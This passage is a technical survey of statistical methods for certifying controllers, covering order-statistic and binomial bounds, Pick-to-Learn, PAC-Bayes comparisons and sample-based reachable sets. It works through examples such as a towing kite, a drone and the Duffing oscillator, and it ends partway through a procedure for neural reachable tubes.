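Karg and colleagues extended the test from pass or fail to any number a simulator can compute from a run. For their towing kite, this number was the largest shortfall below the minimum height of 100 metres during a 60-second flight. The shortfall is negative if the kite stays above the minimum throughout.

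The guarantee for the largest sampled value extends to the other order statistics (the sampled values sorted by size). The engineer fixes r in advance, reports the r-th largest value, and uses the binomial condition for k = r − 1 failures after dividing β by the number of controllers compared.

Karg and colleagues trained four networks, each with about 4,800 weights, to imitate planners that kept an extra distance of 0, 2, 4 or 6 metres from the height limit. With ε = 0.02, β = 10⁻⁶ and r = 4, which allowed three runs to be discarded, the explicit formula gave N = 1,388.

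| Extra distance | Runs that stayed above 100 m | Fourth-largest shortfall | Average pull on the tether |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m | 660 | 1.682 m | 227.5 kN |
| 2 m | 1,380 | 0.273 m | 226.0 kN |
| 4 m | 1,385 | −0.316 m | 224.2 kN |
| 6 m | 1,387 | −1.818 m | 222.2 kN |

They chose the network with 4 metres of extra distance. At least 98% of its flights stay 0.316 metres or more above the limit, and its average pull is only 1.5% lower than that of the network with no extra distance. The bounds for the rejected networks are also valid. The 2-metre network fails a pass-or-fail test that allows three failures, but at most 2% of its flights fall more than 0.27 metres below the limit. An engineer who could lower the limit by that much could still use it.

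The same runs can also certify performance. For the chosen network, Karg and colleagues report that at most 2% of flights have an average pull below 111 kN, about half the overall average. This claim has its own β of 10⁻⁶, so the height and pull claims both hold with confidence 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁶.

An order statistic bounds a quantile, a value that only a share ε of runs exceeds. The average over the worst share ε of runs, called the conditional value at risk, also depends on how bad those runs are. The earlier drone stays within 1 metre of its course except in gusts of probability 0.0005, which throw it 50 metres off. Its quantile for ε = 0.01 is below 1 metre. But one in twenty of the worst 1% of runs has an error of 50 metres, so the average over the worst 1% is at least 2.5 metres.

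Bounding this average from samples requires an upper limit B on how bad a run can be, since an event that never appeared in the sample could otherwise have any size. Suppose all N runs stay below a value m. The zero-failure bound limits the probability of exceeding m to about p = ln(1/β)/N. In the worst case, all the runs above m reach B and the others are at m, so for p ≤ ε

average over the worst share ε ≤ m + (p/ε) · (B − m).

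With 1,146 runs, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, p equals ε and the bound is just B. With 114,600 runs, the bound is 1.99 metres when m = 1 metre and B = 100 metres. A useful bound on the average therefore took about a hundred times as many runs as a bound on the quantile.

### Robot policies tested on real hardware

Researchers who train robots to handle objects often have only tens of real runs, because someone has to reset the scene after each one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials. The two-sided 95% interval for its success rate extends down to 83.2%, so V could be as high as 16.8%. Showing V ≤ 1% with β = 0.05 would take 299 runs without a failure.

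Measuring a single success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs in the worst case, according to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). Comparing two policies can take fewer runs if both start from the same arrangement of objects each time. Only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better, and 57 pairs are typically enough to detect a difference of twenty points. The survey also quotes a warning from Kress-Gazit and colleagues that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they use too few trials. RoboArena ran hundreds of double-blind comparisons at seven institutions but, according to the survey, published neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

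Sequential tests reduce the number of trials needed by letting researchers stop once the evidence is strong enough. Unlike ordinary binomial bounds, they account for repeated checks of the data when calculating error. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that compares policies using 10 to 50 trials and saves up to 32% of the trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to scores more informative than success or failure. These tests determine which of two policies is better but do not bound V, so the better policy may still fail half the time.

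Another common practice is to report a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution for the success rate given the data. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) initially assumes that all success rates are equally likely, so after s successes in n runs the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1. For 20 successes in 20 runs, the success rate is above 83.9% with probability 97.5%. This bound is close to the 83.2% above, but the posterior, unlike β, gives the probability that this particular policy is bad, provided the initial assumption is right.

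All of these calculations treat the runs as independent. Runs on one robot with one operator in one continuous session may not be, as *Physical AI* points out. Researchers also often combine different tasks in one figure, which then describes only that mix of tasks. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) is more explicit about this. It defines a distribution over objects, lighting and positions and computes a confidence interval for the policy's average score over that distribution. (It supplements the real runs with simulated ones.)

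### Perception inside the loop or bounded separately

A perception component estimates the system's state from camera images or other sensor data. One way to certify it is to test complete runs with the component in the loop. Karg and colleagues did this with a conventional estimator, an extended Kalman filter, which computed the kite's state from noisy measurements. They considered it impossible, for nonlinear systems in general, to bound the estimation error, the imitation error and the planner's approximation error separately. All three errors were present in the 1,388 runs, so the certificate covers their combined effect.

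A neural network that reads camera images could replace the filter without changing the mathematics. Each scenario would then also include the lighting, the background and whatever else affects the images, so the runs would have to take place in the real world or in a simulator that produces realistic images. If the engineer later changes the controller or the perception network, the certificate no longer applies.

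The other way is to bound the estimation error and rely on a robust controller for safety. The engineer records runs while an accurate reference system, such as motion capture, measures the true state, then computes the largest distance between the estimated and true states in each run. An order statistic of these values gives a margin r that the error exceeds in at most a fraction ε of runs. If the controller provably keeps the system safe whenever the error stays within r, then V ≤ ε. The recorded runs don't need to include any near-crashes.

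The error has to be the maximum over a whole run. Suppose the engineer tests single images instead and finds that the error exceeds r in 0.1% of them. A 64-step flight uses 64 images, so up to 6.4% of flights could contain at least one error above r.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, note that earlier studies of this kind, including those on perception, require the recorded runs and the later runs to have the same distribution. Their study bounds a different error, that of a learned model of how the system moves, but the margin enters the controller in much the same way. The same difficulty arises because r affects the controller's behaviour, which determines which states the system visits and how large the errors are there.

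### The new controller visits other states

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which the difficulty is fatal. The state x is a single number that starts somewhere between 0 and 1 and must never fall below 0. The true system and the learned model are

ẋ = −(1 + x)·u (true), ẋ = u (learned).

The old controller always applies u = −0.3, so x increases and every run is safe. The model's error is (2 + x)·|u|. Over a run of two time units, the largest error is between 0.85 and 1.39, depending on the starting point, and it stays below r = 1.34 in 90% of runs.

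The engineer now gives this margin to a safety filter, which changes the input as little as possible while keeping the system safe according to the learned model, for any error up to r. In the learned model, a positive input moves x away from the limit, so the filter requires

u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x.

In the true system, a positive input moves x towards the limit. Every run becomes unsafe within 1.2 time units. The largest model error is now about 2.7, twice the margin, so a bound that held in 90% of the old runs fails in all the new ones. More data would not have helped, because r is already the exact 90% quantile under the old controller.

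This model is an extreme case because it has the wrong sign, but errors can also differ greatly between states when a network performs well. Karg and colleagues trained networks on states from closed-loop runs of the planner. The mean squared error was 0.0087 on other states from such runs and 0.2105, about 24 times larger, on states drawn from the whole feasible region. They did not consider the larger error critical, since their controller operates near the planner's trajectories and they tested it in closed loop afterwards. But an error bound measured near those trajectories could be far too low for a controller that reaches other states.

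The most reliable remedy is to freeze the new controller, including its margin, and test it on fresh runs. This is an ordinary test of a fixed controller, and in the example a single run would reveal the problem. The circularity returns only if the engineer then uses those runs to change the margin. In the example, this would make matters worse by at least doubling the margin each time, because the model error at x = 0 is twice the current margin.

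Fresh runs have the drawback that the new controller makes them without any guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore limit in advance how much the error can grow. They assume that changing the margin from r to r′ changes the largest error of a run by at most κ·|r′ − r|, for the same starting state. If q is the bound measured under the current controller, any new margin with

r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|

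is valid for the controller that uses it. When q is smaller than r, the smallest such margin is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). When q is larger, it is (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ < 1. In the example with the wrong sign, κ is at least 2 for margins above 1, so this method can't repair it either.

The test used a simulated vehicle in a maze with 17 round obstacles. Each round used 200 runs to measure the error and 500 to check the result, with κ = 0.3 and β = 0.05. Setting ε = 0.1 meant that the error should stay within the margin in at least 90% of runs. When the margin was measured only once, under the initial controller, the error stayed within it in only 66.8% of runs. Measuring again in every round without allowing for the shift raised this to 87.2%, and the new method raised it to 99.8%.

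All three methods kept the vehicle safe in every run, so the experiment shows that the shift can invalidate an error bound but not that the new method prevents collisions. Some of the excess over 90% comes from a loose confidence correction, which sets q to the third-largest of the 200 errors, whereas the exact binomial condition would allow the thirteenth-largest. In another test, on an inverted pendulum, the margin measured once worked well. The guarantee also depends on κ, whose theoretical value can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Estimating κ from data is possible but reduces the confidence.

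Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, transfer a guarantee between controllers without measuring an error at all. Their method applies to controllers that choose actions at random, as many do in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. Suppose that in every state, the new controller is at most R times as likely as the old one to choose any given action. Over T steps, any particular trajectory then becomes at most Rᵀ times as likely. If the old controller has V ≤ ε, the new one has

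V ≤ ε · Rᵀ.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the old controller gave ε = 0.009 with β = 10⁻⁷. With R = 1.12, the limit for the new controller is about 0.1, and the robot reached the goal only 2.1% faster. Near R = 1.25, the limit reaches 1 and becomes useless. For a 64-step drone flight, even R = 1.037 would raise the limit tenfold.

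Cloete and colleagues also tested each new controller directly with 1,000 fresh runs. The limits from these runs stayed near 0.025 over the range of R in which the transferred limit rose from 0.009 to 1. When they trained the new controller with the restriction on R already in force, the limit from fresh runs was still 0.025 at R = 100.

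## Training and certifying on the same data: the Pick-to-Learn algorithm

An engineer with 200 recorded flights and no simulator has to decide how many to keep for testing. With β = 0.01, a test on 100 flights with no failures supports V ≤ 4.5%, but leaves only 100 flights for training. Testing on 20 leaves 180 for training, but even with no failures it supports only V ≤ 20.6%. Paccagnan and colleagues show the same trade-off for a classifier of handwritten digits, which makes more errors when there is less training data. When there is less test data, the bound is further above the true error rate.

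The Pick-to-Learn algorithm avoids splitting the data between training and certification. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023) introduced it for machine learning in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, and the paper that supplied the drone example extended it to control in December 2025. The algorithm runs an existing training method in a loop and gives it only a few scenarios, chosen so that the compression bound ε̄ applies to the result.

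### The loop

The engineer supplies N scenarios, a training method, an initial controller and a pass-or-fail requirement. The loop also needs a ranking of failures from worst to mildest, for example by how far the drone entered an unsafe zone. It then runs as follows:

1. Start with the initial controller and an empty list T.
2. Run the current controller on every scenario that is not in T. If it passes all of them, stop.
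3. Otherwise, add to T the scenario on which it failed worst.
4. Retrain the controller on the scenarios in T alone, and go back to step 2.

The algorithm returns the final controller and the list T, whose length is k. The controller passes every scenario outside T but may fail on some inside it.

Pick-to-Learn works with any training method that produces the same controller whenever it receives the same list of scenarios, so the engineer has to fix any random seeds in advance. The method can be gradient descent on a neural network, and it doesn't have to find an optimum. The initial controller must not depend on the N scenarios. If the engineer designs it from recorded flights, those flights no longer count towards N.

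### Why any training method becomes a compression

Gradient descent on all 200 flights gives no useful compression, because every flight influences the weights. Inside the Pick-to-Learn loop, gradient descent trains only on the flights in T, so T is enough to rebuild the final controller. The bound also requires preference, which means that deleting unselected scenarios never changes the selection.

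Suppose the loop picks flights 57, 12 and 140, in that order, and then stops. If we delete flight 88, which it never picked, and start again, the loop produces the same list. The initial controller is the same, and flight 57 is still its worst failure because it was the worst in the larger set. Retraining on flight 57 therefore gives the same second controller, for which flight 12 is again the worst, and the third pick is flight 140 for the same reason. The resulting controller passes all the remaining flights, so the loop stops. The argument works for any set of unpicked flights and doesn't depend on the details of the training method.

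A bound on V also requires that every failure on a new scenario would change the selection. To check this, run the loop on the three picked flights plus a new one. If the loop picks the new flight early, the selection has changed. Otherwise it reaches the same final controller as before, and if that controller fails on the new flight, the loop cannot stop and has to add it. V is therefore at most the probability that a new scenario changes the selection, and with confidence 1 − β

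V ≤ ε̄(k, β, N).

For N = 200 and β = 0.01, three picks give V ≤ 6.4% and 20 picks give V ≤ 18.8%.

The converse does not hold, because the loop may pick a new flight at an early stage, when the controller is still poor, even though the final controller would have handled it. The probability of a changed selection can therefore be well above V, and the bound has to cover that larger probability.

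Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) proved in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* that no sharper formula for ε̄ can hold for every selection rule with the preference property. A sharper one might exist for rules with more structure. In their example, the scenarios are random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. A selection rule sorts them and keeps the smallest ones for as long as the j-th smallest is at most ε̄(j − 1, β, N) + η, where η is a tiny positive number. If the rule stops after k < N numbers, a new number changes the selection exactly when it is at most ε̄(k, β, N) + η, so the probability of a change is slightly above the bound. As η shrinks to zero, the probability that the rule stops before keeping all N numbers approaches β, which is the failure probability that the guarantee allows.

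### Stopping early

The basic loop continues until the controller no longer fails on any unpicked scenario, which can take many picks. Paccagnan and colleagues also describe a version, P2L+, that may stop at any point. The engineer then adds the number of unpicked scenarios on which the controller still fails to k. The bound is the same function ε̄ evaluated at this total.

Suppose N = 1,000 flights, β = 10⁻⁶, and the loop stops after ten picks, when 40 of the other flights still fail. The picks and remaining failures total 50, so V is at most 9.8%. If removing the last failures had taken 90 more picks, the total would have been 100 and the upper limit on V would have been 16.1%.

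The engineer can also let the loop run to the end, store every intermediate controller and choose one afterwards. If each controller's limit is computed with β/N instead of β, all the limits hold at once with confidence 1 − β. This raises the limits only slightly because ε̄ depends logarithmically on β.

P2L+ separates the rule for picking scenarios from the property the engineer wants to certify, so one design can have several certificates. If each run has a cost, the engineer can count the unpicked runs above each of ten cost levels and get a limit on the probability of exceeding each level. Together, the ten limits bound the whole distribution of the cost with confidence 1 − 10β.

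### A smaller reachable set

Paccagnan and colleagues first tested the method on the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two states:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁(1 − x₁²) − 0.05x₂ + 0.4·cos(1.3t).

The initial state is random, and the task is to find a small region that contains the state at time 100 with high probability. The training method fits a polynomial that is small where the data are dense and large elsewhere. The region is the set of points where the polynomial is no larger than its highest value on the training points. A data point outside the region is a failure, and the worst failure is the one with the largest polynomial value.

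They used N = 2,000 final states and β = 0.01, with 200 of the states used for the initial region. The average limit on V over 20,000 repetitions was 3.4%, which corresponds to about 36 picks out of 1,800. They compared Pick-to-Learn with a plain held-out test and with conformal prediction, which sets the size of the region from held-out data. For each of these two methods, they tried nine ways to split the data and kept the best, at a comparable certified limit. The median region had an area of 0.36 with Pick-to-Learn and 0.41 with either of the other methods. The Pick-to-Learn region also missed fewer new states on average.

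### Two controllers and a comparison with PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") are another way to certify a design on its own training data. The engineer fixes a probability distribution Q₀ over all possible controllers before seeing the data, and afterwards chooses a distribution Q that favours those that did well. One common version states that, with confidence 1 − β,

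V(Q) ≤ V̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√N/β)) / (2N)).

V(Q) is the average violation probability of a controller drawn from Q, and V̂(Q) is the corresponding failure rate on the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much Q differs from Q₀. If Q₀ is uniform over 10,000 controllers and Q puts all its probability on one of them, KL is ln(10,000), or 9.2. For N = 128 and β = 0.01, the square root is then 0.26.

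The comparison used a linear system with one state, xₜ₊₁ = 0.8xₜ + 0.1uₜ + wₜ, and a controller with two adjustable numbers, each limited to 100 values. A run failed if its cost exceeded 4. For PAC-Bayes, Paccagnan and colleagues used a different bound, due to Catoni, that also covers a single controller drawn from Q. With N = 128, the averages over 10,000 repetitions were:

| | Pick-to-Learn | PAC-Bayes |
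| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified limit on V | 0.294 | 0.353 |
| Actual V | 0.164 | 0.179 |

The limit of 0.294 corresponds to about 20 picks. The final controller fails in 16.4% of runs, which would be about 21 of the 127 runs that count towards N. The loop stops only once every failed run has been picked, so nearly all the picks were probably runs on which the final controller still failed.

The second controller was a neural network that steers two robots through a narrow opening from random starting positions. The cost combined control effort, distance from the targets and a penalty for collisions. The certificate bounded the probability that this cost exceeds 50, but did not directly bound the probability of a collision. The earlier work that introduced this task gave no PAC-Bayes certificate for it, probably because the computation was too heavy. The experiment therefore shows that Pick-to-Learn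 can produce a certificate for a network of this kind, but there was no other certificate to compare it with.

### The drone

An established way to certify the drone's task, reaching its goal within 64 steps without entering an unsafe zone, uses an abstraction. The engineer divides the states and inputs into cells and uses the recorded gusts to compute an interval that contains, with high confidence, the true probability of moving from one cell to another. The engineer then chooses the controller that maximizes the chance of success under the worst probabilities in these intervals, and this worst-case chance is the certificate. It tends to be pessimistic because it is based on the worst case in every interval at once.

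Paccagnan and colleagues trained the controller inside the loop with the same abstraction, but with narrower intervals. Narrowing them is legitimate because the intervals now only help to find a controller, while the certificate comes from ε̄. With 50 recorded gust sequences and β = 0.008, Pick-to-Learn certified an average success probability above 64%, against 38% for the abstraction alone. Its controllers were also better, particularly with few sequences.

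The abstraction treats the gusts within a flight as independent, which gives it 64 times as much data. Pick-to-Learn makes the same assumption in its design step but not in its guarantee. If successive gusts were correlated, the controller might be worse, but the bound on V would still hold.

### Robust control without convexity

The paper's last experiment compares Pick-to-Learn with a convex scenario program. The task was to find one gain matrix that limits the average effect of random disturbances on a linear system with uncertain parameters. The convex program requires a single auxiliary matrix that proves stability for all 10,000 sampled systems. Paccagnan and colleagues widened the parameter ranges step by step for two systems, one of them a helicopter model. Beyond a certain width, the convex program could no longer stabilize all the sampled systems.

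Pick-to-Learn ran a non-convex solver on only the picked systems, with a separate auxiliary matrix for each. It found good controllers where the convex program failed. The solver may stop short of the optimum without affecting this bound, whereas the convex scenario theorem requires an optimal solution.

### What the loop costs

With k picks, the engineer trains k controllers instead of one. The early ones take little compute because T is short, and each controller can start from the previous one's weights. The loop can also add several scenarios per round, with a similar guarantee. Still, *Pick-to-Learn and Self-Certified Gaussian Process Approximations* (Marks and Paccagnan, 2025) lists computational overhead among the method's limitations, along with its reliance on consistent data, meaning data that a trained model can fit without errors.

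The ranking affects k but not the validity of the guarantee. In the drone experiment, the loop took failed flights in a fixed arbitrary order, and Paccagnan and colleagues say that better rules may exist. If a few recorded flights met gusts that no controller could survive, a loop that always takes the worst failure may first pick those flights, from which the controller can learn little.

An engineer who dislikes the result may want to try another training method on the same scenarios. Paccagnan and colleagues allow this if the stated β is multiplied by the number of attempts. Strictly, that correction covers only methods chosen before anyone saw the data. If the engineer studies which flights failed and changes the training method to suit them, the new method depends on flights outside T, so the argument about deleted flights no longer applies.

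### When a held-out test does as well

The inventors of Pick-to-Learn ran all of these comparisons, and only the oscillator experiment included a held-out test. In the linear benchmark, such a test would probably have given a tighter bound. If an engineer designed the controller from 28 of the 128 runs, and it failed as often as the Pick-to-Learn controller, about 16 of the other 100 runs would fail. The binomial condition would then give V ≤ 26.3%, compared with 29.4% for Pick-to-Learn. A controller with two adjustable numbers should not need many more than 28 runs to design. For the drone, a test on 30 of the 50 flights would certify about 65% success even with four failures, so it would match Pick-to-Learn if the other 20 flights were enough to design a controller that good.

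An outside group supplies a larger case. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2024), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, trained networks to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, with roughly 10,600 training images per pair and β = 0.01. These are their results for two of the five pairs:

| | 0 and 8 | 4 and 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of images picked | 0.87% | 2.23% |
| Certified limit on the error rate | 1.04% | 2.53% |
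| Test error, Pick-to-Learn | 0.25% | 0.77% |
| Test error, ordinary training | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The network does remarkably well for one trained on only 1 or 2% of the images. But the limit can never fall below the share of images picked, and for 4 and 9 that share is about three times the actual error rate. Holding back a fifth of the images and training normally on the rest would give limits of about 0.6% and 0.9%, if the smaller training set did not noticeably raise the error rate.

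Bazinet and colleagues also derived compression bounds that cover the size of a loss as well as the rate of failures. On the full set of ten digits, a PAC-Bayes method gave a tighter bound on the loss than their bound did for Pick-to-Learn, the reverse of the result on the linear benchmark. They explain that the PAC-Bayes method minimizes its bound during training, whereas Pick-to-Learn always picks the worst case and so cannot control the trade-off between reducing errors and lengthening the list.

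A held-out test is therefore hard to beat when a simulator can easily produce more runs, or when the design stops improving long before all the data are used. Pick-to-Learn has the advantage when every scenario is hard to obtain, the design still benefits from more of them, and a short list T is enough. In the oscillator experiment, 36 picks were enough, and the shape of the region depended on having the rare states at its edge in the data.

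## Reachable sets estimated from sampled trajectories

Engineers often want to know where a controlled system can end up, for example so that other vehicles can keep clear of it. The reachable set at time T contains every state the system can be in at that time, given the allowed starting states and disturbances. It is rarely possible to compute this set exactly. A probabilistic reachable set R is a set that satisfies

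P{x_T ∈ R} ≥ 1 − ε,

where x_T is the state at time T. As before, a scenario δ consists of a starting state and a disturbance sequence, and V is the probability that a new run ends outside R.

A probabilistic reachable set can omit states that the system can reach and include states that it can't. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (2021) describes the lack of guaranteed containment as the main disadvantage of estimating reachable sets from data. The whole state space also satisfies the definition, so the task is to find a small set that does.

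### One final time or the whole trajectory

A set for the final time places no limits on the path. A drone that crosses an unsafe zone at step 30 can still end its flight inside R at step 64. A probabilistic reachable tube is a sequence of sets R₁, …, R_T with

P{xₜ ∈ Rₜ for every t from 1 to T} ≥ 1 − ε.

Certifying the set for each step separately at level ε does not certify the tube they form at ε, because the failure rates can add up over the steps. To certify the tube, the engineer has to count a flight as a violation if it leaves the tube at any step.

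### The smallest ellipsoid around the samples

Devonport and Arcak, in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization* (2020), turned the search for a small set into a convex scenario program. They simulate N random runs, record the end states z₁, …, z_N and solve

minimize −log det A, subject to ‖Azᵢ − b‖ ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, N.

The solution is the set of points x with ‖Ax − b‖ ≤ 1. With the Euclidean norm, this set is an ellipsoid, and minimizing −log det A minimizes its volume. Other norms give other shapes. The maximum norm with a diagonal A gives the smallest box around the samples, which the engineer can find by taking the minimum and maximum of each coordinate.

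The program is convex in A and b however complicated the dynamics are, because the dynamics only determine where the points zᵢ lie. The method can therefore be used with a neural network controller and a black-box simulator.

In n dimensions, the symmetric matrix A has n(n + 1)/2 free entries and b has n, so d = n(n + 3)/2. If A is diagonal, d is only 2n. Devonport and Arcak use an explicit sample-size formula that is slightly sharper than the one with the factor 2/ε:

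N ≥ (1.582/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d).

For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹ it gives:

| States n | d, ellipsoid | N, ellipsoid | d, diagonal A | N, diagonal A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 27 | 1,510 | 12 | 1,036 |
| 12 | 90 | 3,504 | 24 | 1,416 |

With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, an ellipsoid in 12 dimensions needs 16,060 runs by this formula and about 13,600 by the exact theorem.

The six-state row is Devonport and Arcak's example, a motorized leg brace that helps its user stand up in 3.5 seconds. The uncertainty is a 5% variation in body weight, which affects 12 parameters of the model. They computed ellipsoids for the start, middle and end of the movement, then tested them on 46,052 new runs. The ellipsoids missed 0.29%, 0.73% and 0.36% of these runs, far less than the permitted 5%. The guarantee that a run stays inside all three is weaker, since the three permitted failure rates can add up to 15%,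 and it doesn't cover the times in between.

A full tube needs many more parameters. For the six-state drone, 64 ellipsoids have 1,728 parameters, which would require about 275,000 flights for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵. Simpler shapes reduce the count. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) allows a ball at each step, and 64 balls have 448 parameters. The engineer can reduce the count much further by using one batch of flights to fix the shape and position of all 64 ellipsoids, and a second batch to choose a single factor that scales them all. This second problem has d = 1, so it needs only 1,146 fresh flights.

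### Sets that follow curved or separate regions

An ellipsoid around a crescent-shaped cloud of end states also covers the empty space inside the curve. Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Support Set Estimation with Christoffel Functions*, use a polynomial that adapts to the shape of the data. Let z(x) be the list of all products of the coordinates of x up to degree m, and let M be the average of z(xᵢ)z(xᵢ)ᵀ over the samples, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The inverse Christoffel function is

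C(x) = z(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ z(x),

and the estimated reachable set contains every x for which C(x) is no larger than its highest value on the samples.

C(x) is large if some polynomial of degree m equals 1 at x but stays close to 0 on the data. Suppose half the end states lie near −1 on the real line and half near 1. With m = 1, the polynomial is a straight line, and no line that equals 1 in the gap between the clusters can be close to 0 at both, so the gap belongs to the set. With m = 2, the parabola 1 − x² equals 1 in the middle of the gap and is close to 0 at both clusters, so C is very large in the gap and the set splits in two.

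This flexibility makes the a priori guarantee expensive. C is a polynomial of degree 2m, so the VC dimension of these sets is at most the number of coefficients such a polynomial has. Devonport and colleagues derive

N ≥ (5/ε) · (ln(4/β) + C(n + 2m, n) · ln(40/ε)),

where C(n + 2m, n) is that number of coefficients. For n = 12 and m = 2 there are 1,820 of them, and with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹ the formula requires about 1.2 million runs, compared with 3,504 for an ellipsoid.

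Their PAC-Bayes bound needed a tenth as many samples in some examples. It limits the average failure rate of randomly drawn sets, and any point outside the reported set lies outside a random one with probability at least 0.317. The reported set's failure rate is therefore at most 1/0.317 = 3.15 times that average. The bound also applies to versions of C with infinite VC dimension, but the engineer doesn't know in advance how many samples are needed and has to collect batches until the bound is low enough.

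*Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* (2023) reduces the number of runs needed by computing the polynomial from one batch and setting the threshold with another. If the threshold is the highest value of C on the second batch, 405 runs in that batch are enough for the same ε and β.

### Holding out half the runs

Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak (2024), in *Nonconvex scenario optimization for data-driven reachability*, computed the guarantee from the number of support scenarios instead of the VC dimension. One of their reachable-set estimates is the region where a sum of bell-shaped functions exceeds a threshold. Finding the smallest such region that contains all the samples is a non-convex problem, and counting the support scenarios requires solving it once more for each sample.

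Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, compared this method with a plain held-out test. Both methods had 3,000 simulated runs and β = 10⁻⁹. The support-scenario method used all of them to fit the set, while the holdout method split them, with the best of nine splits shown here:

| | Duffing oscillator, 2 states | Quadrotor, 6 states |
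| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on V, support scenarios | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Limit on V, holdout | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Best split, fitting/testing | 1,500/1,500 | 1,000/2,000 |
| Time, support scenarios | 22 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| Time, holdout | 10–15 seconds | 35–50 seconds |

The holdout sets were almost exactly the same size as the others, even though their shapes were fitted to fewer runs. With only ten runs for fitting, the set became much smaller and the limit on V rose to 78% for the oscillator. With only ten for testing, the limit was 87%. Choosing the best of nine splits afterwards multiplies β by nine, which makes little difference when β is 10⁻⁹.

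On the same oscillator, Pick-to-Learn produced a smaller region than a held-out test did, but with a different family of sets. When new runs are cheap, the only real drawback of the holdout method is that some test runs may fall outside the set, whereas the solution of a scenario program contains all its samples by construction. (*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) adds that scenario programs with discarding and conformal prediction yield identical set estimates.)

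Dietrich and colleagues also fitted a tube for a simple linear system to 1,500 trajectories and tested it on 1,500 others. Of these, 138 left the tube at some point, so the limit on V was 14.4%. They did not try the support-scenario method here because it would have required refitting the tube after removing each trajectory.

### A branch that 0.5% of trajectories take

Suppose a delivery drone almost always passes a building on the left, but in 0.5% of flights a gust sends it to the right, over a busy street. The engineer wants a reachable set with ε = 0.01.

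If a scenario program keeps every sample, its estimated set will usually include the street. On average, about six of 1,146 flights take the right-hand branch, and the chance that none does is 0.3%. The smallest ellipsoid containing all the samples then covers both branches and the building between them.

Trying to make the set smaller can remove the right-hand branch. In the exact chance-constrained problem, the smallest set with 99% probability may well leave out this branch, because including it takes up a lot of space and adds only 0.5% of the probability. The sampled methods can leave it out too. If the engineer fits a set to the left-hand branch alone and tests it on 10,000 fresh flights, about 50 of them will fall outside the set, all on the right. With β = 10⁻⁵, the binomial condition gives V ≤ 0.87%, so the set meets the 1% requirement. Alternatively, with 30,000 flights, the engineer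 can discard the 150 or so that went right and still certify 1%.

The certificate is correct in each case, but it does not guarantee that the drone can't reach people on the street. The 0.5% is also an average over all flights. If the drone turns right whenever it starts from one corner of the launch pad, the set is wrong for every flight from that corner.

More samples do not solve this problem while ε stays at 0.01. The engineer must choose an ε below the probability of the rarest branch that matters, or certify the probability of reaching the street as a separate requirement. For ε = 0.001, 11,508 flights without a miss are enough, and a set that omits the branch has practically no chance of passing.

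Another idea, enlarging the set until it contains every reachable state, rarely works, and Dietrich and colleagues show why. Suppose the engineer knows a limit L on how fast the outcome can change with the starting state, and the starting states fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. A smaller ball of failures with radius r has probability rⁿ, so a violation level ε allows a radius of up to ε^(1/n). The requirement can then be exceeded by as much as L · ε^(1/n). For ε = 0.01 this is 0.1L in two dimensions but 0.68L in twelve. Reducing it to 0.1L in twelve dimensions would take ε = 10⁻¹², and so about a trillion runs. The drone's case is even worse because L is enormous when a tiny change in the starting state or the wind can decide which branch the drone takes.

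### Neural reachable tubes

A forward reachable set describes where a system can go from given starting states. To find which starting states are safe, an engineer can use the backward reachable tube, which contains every starting state from which the system enters an unsafe region within a fixed time, whatever the controller does.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes this tube by solving a worst-case control problem. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the unsafe region, negative inside it. For a controller π, let J_π(x) be the smallest value of l along the run that starts at x. The value function W(x) is the largest J_π(x) that any controller can achieve, and the tube consists of the states with W(x) ≤ 0. (The usual symbol is V, which here stands for the violation probability.) The theory also allows for an adversary that chooses the worst disturbance.

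The classical method finds W by solving a partial differential equation on a grid. With 101 points per axis, a three-state system has about a million grid points and a nine-state system has about 10¹⁸. The method becomes impractical beyond about five states. DeepReach instead trains a neural network W̃ to satisfy the equation. W̃ also defines a controller, which always applies the input that makes W̃ rise fastest.

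The network can wrongly assign a positive value to a state from which a crash is unavoidable. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct such errors by simulation. The value the learned controller achieves from x cannot exceed the optimal value, so J_π(x) ≤ W(x). If the learned controller stays safe from x, then x is a safe state, and this check does not require knowing W.

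Their procedure looks for a level c such that the states with W̃(x) > c are safe:

1. Start with c so low that it excludes nothing.
2. Draw N random states with W̃(x) > c and simulate the learned controller from each.
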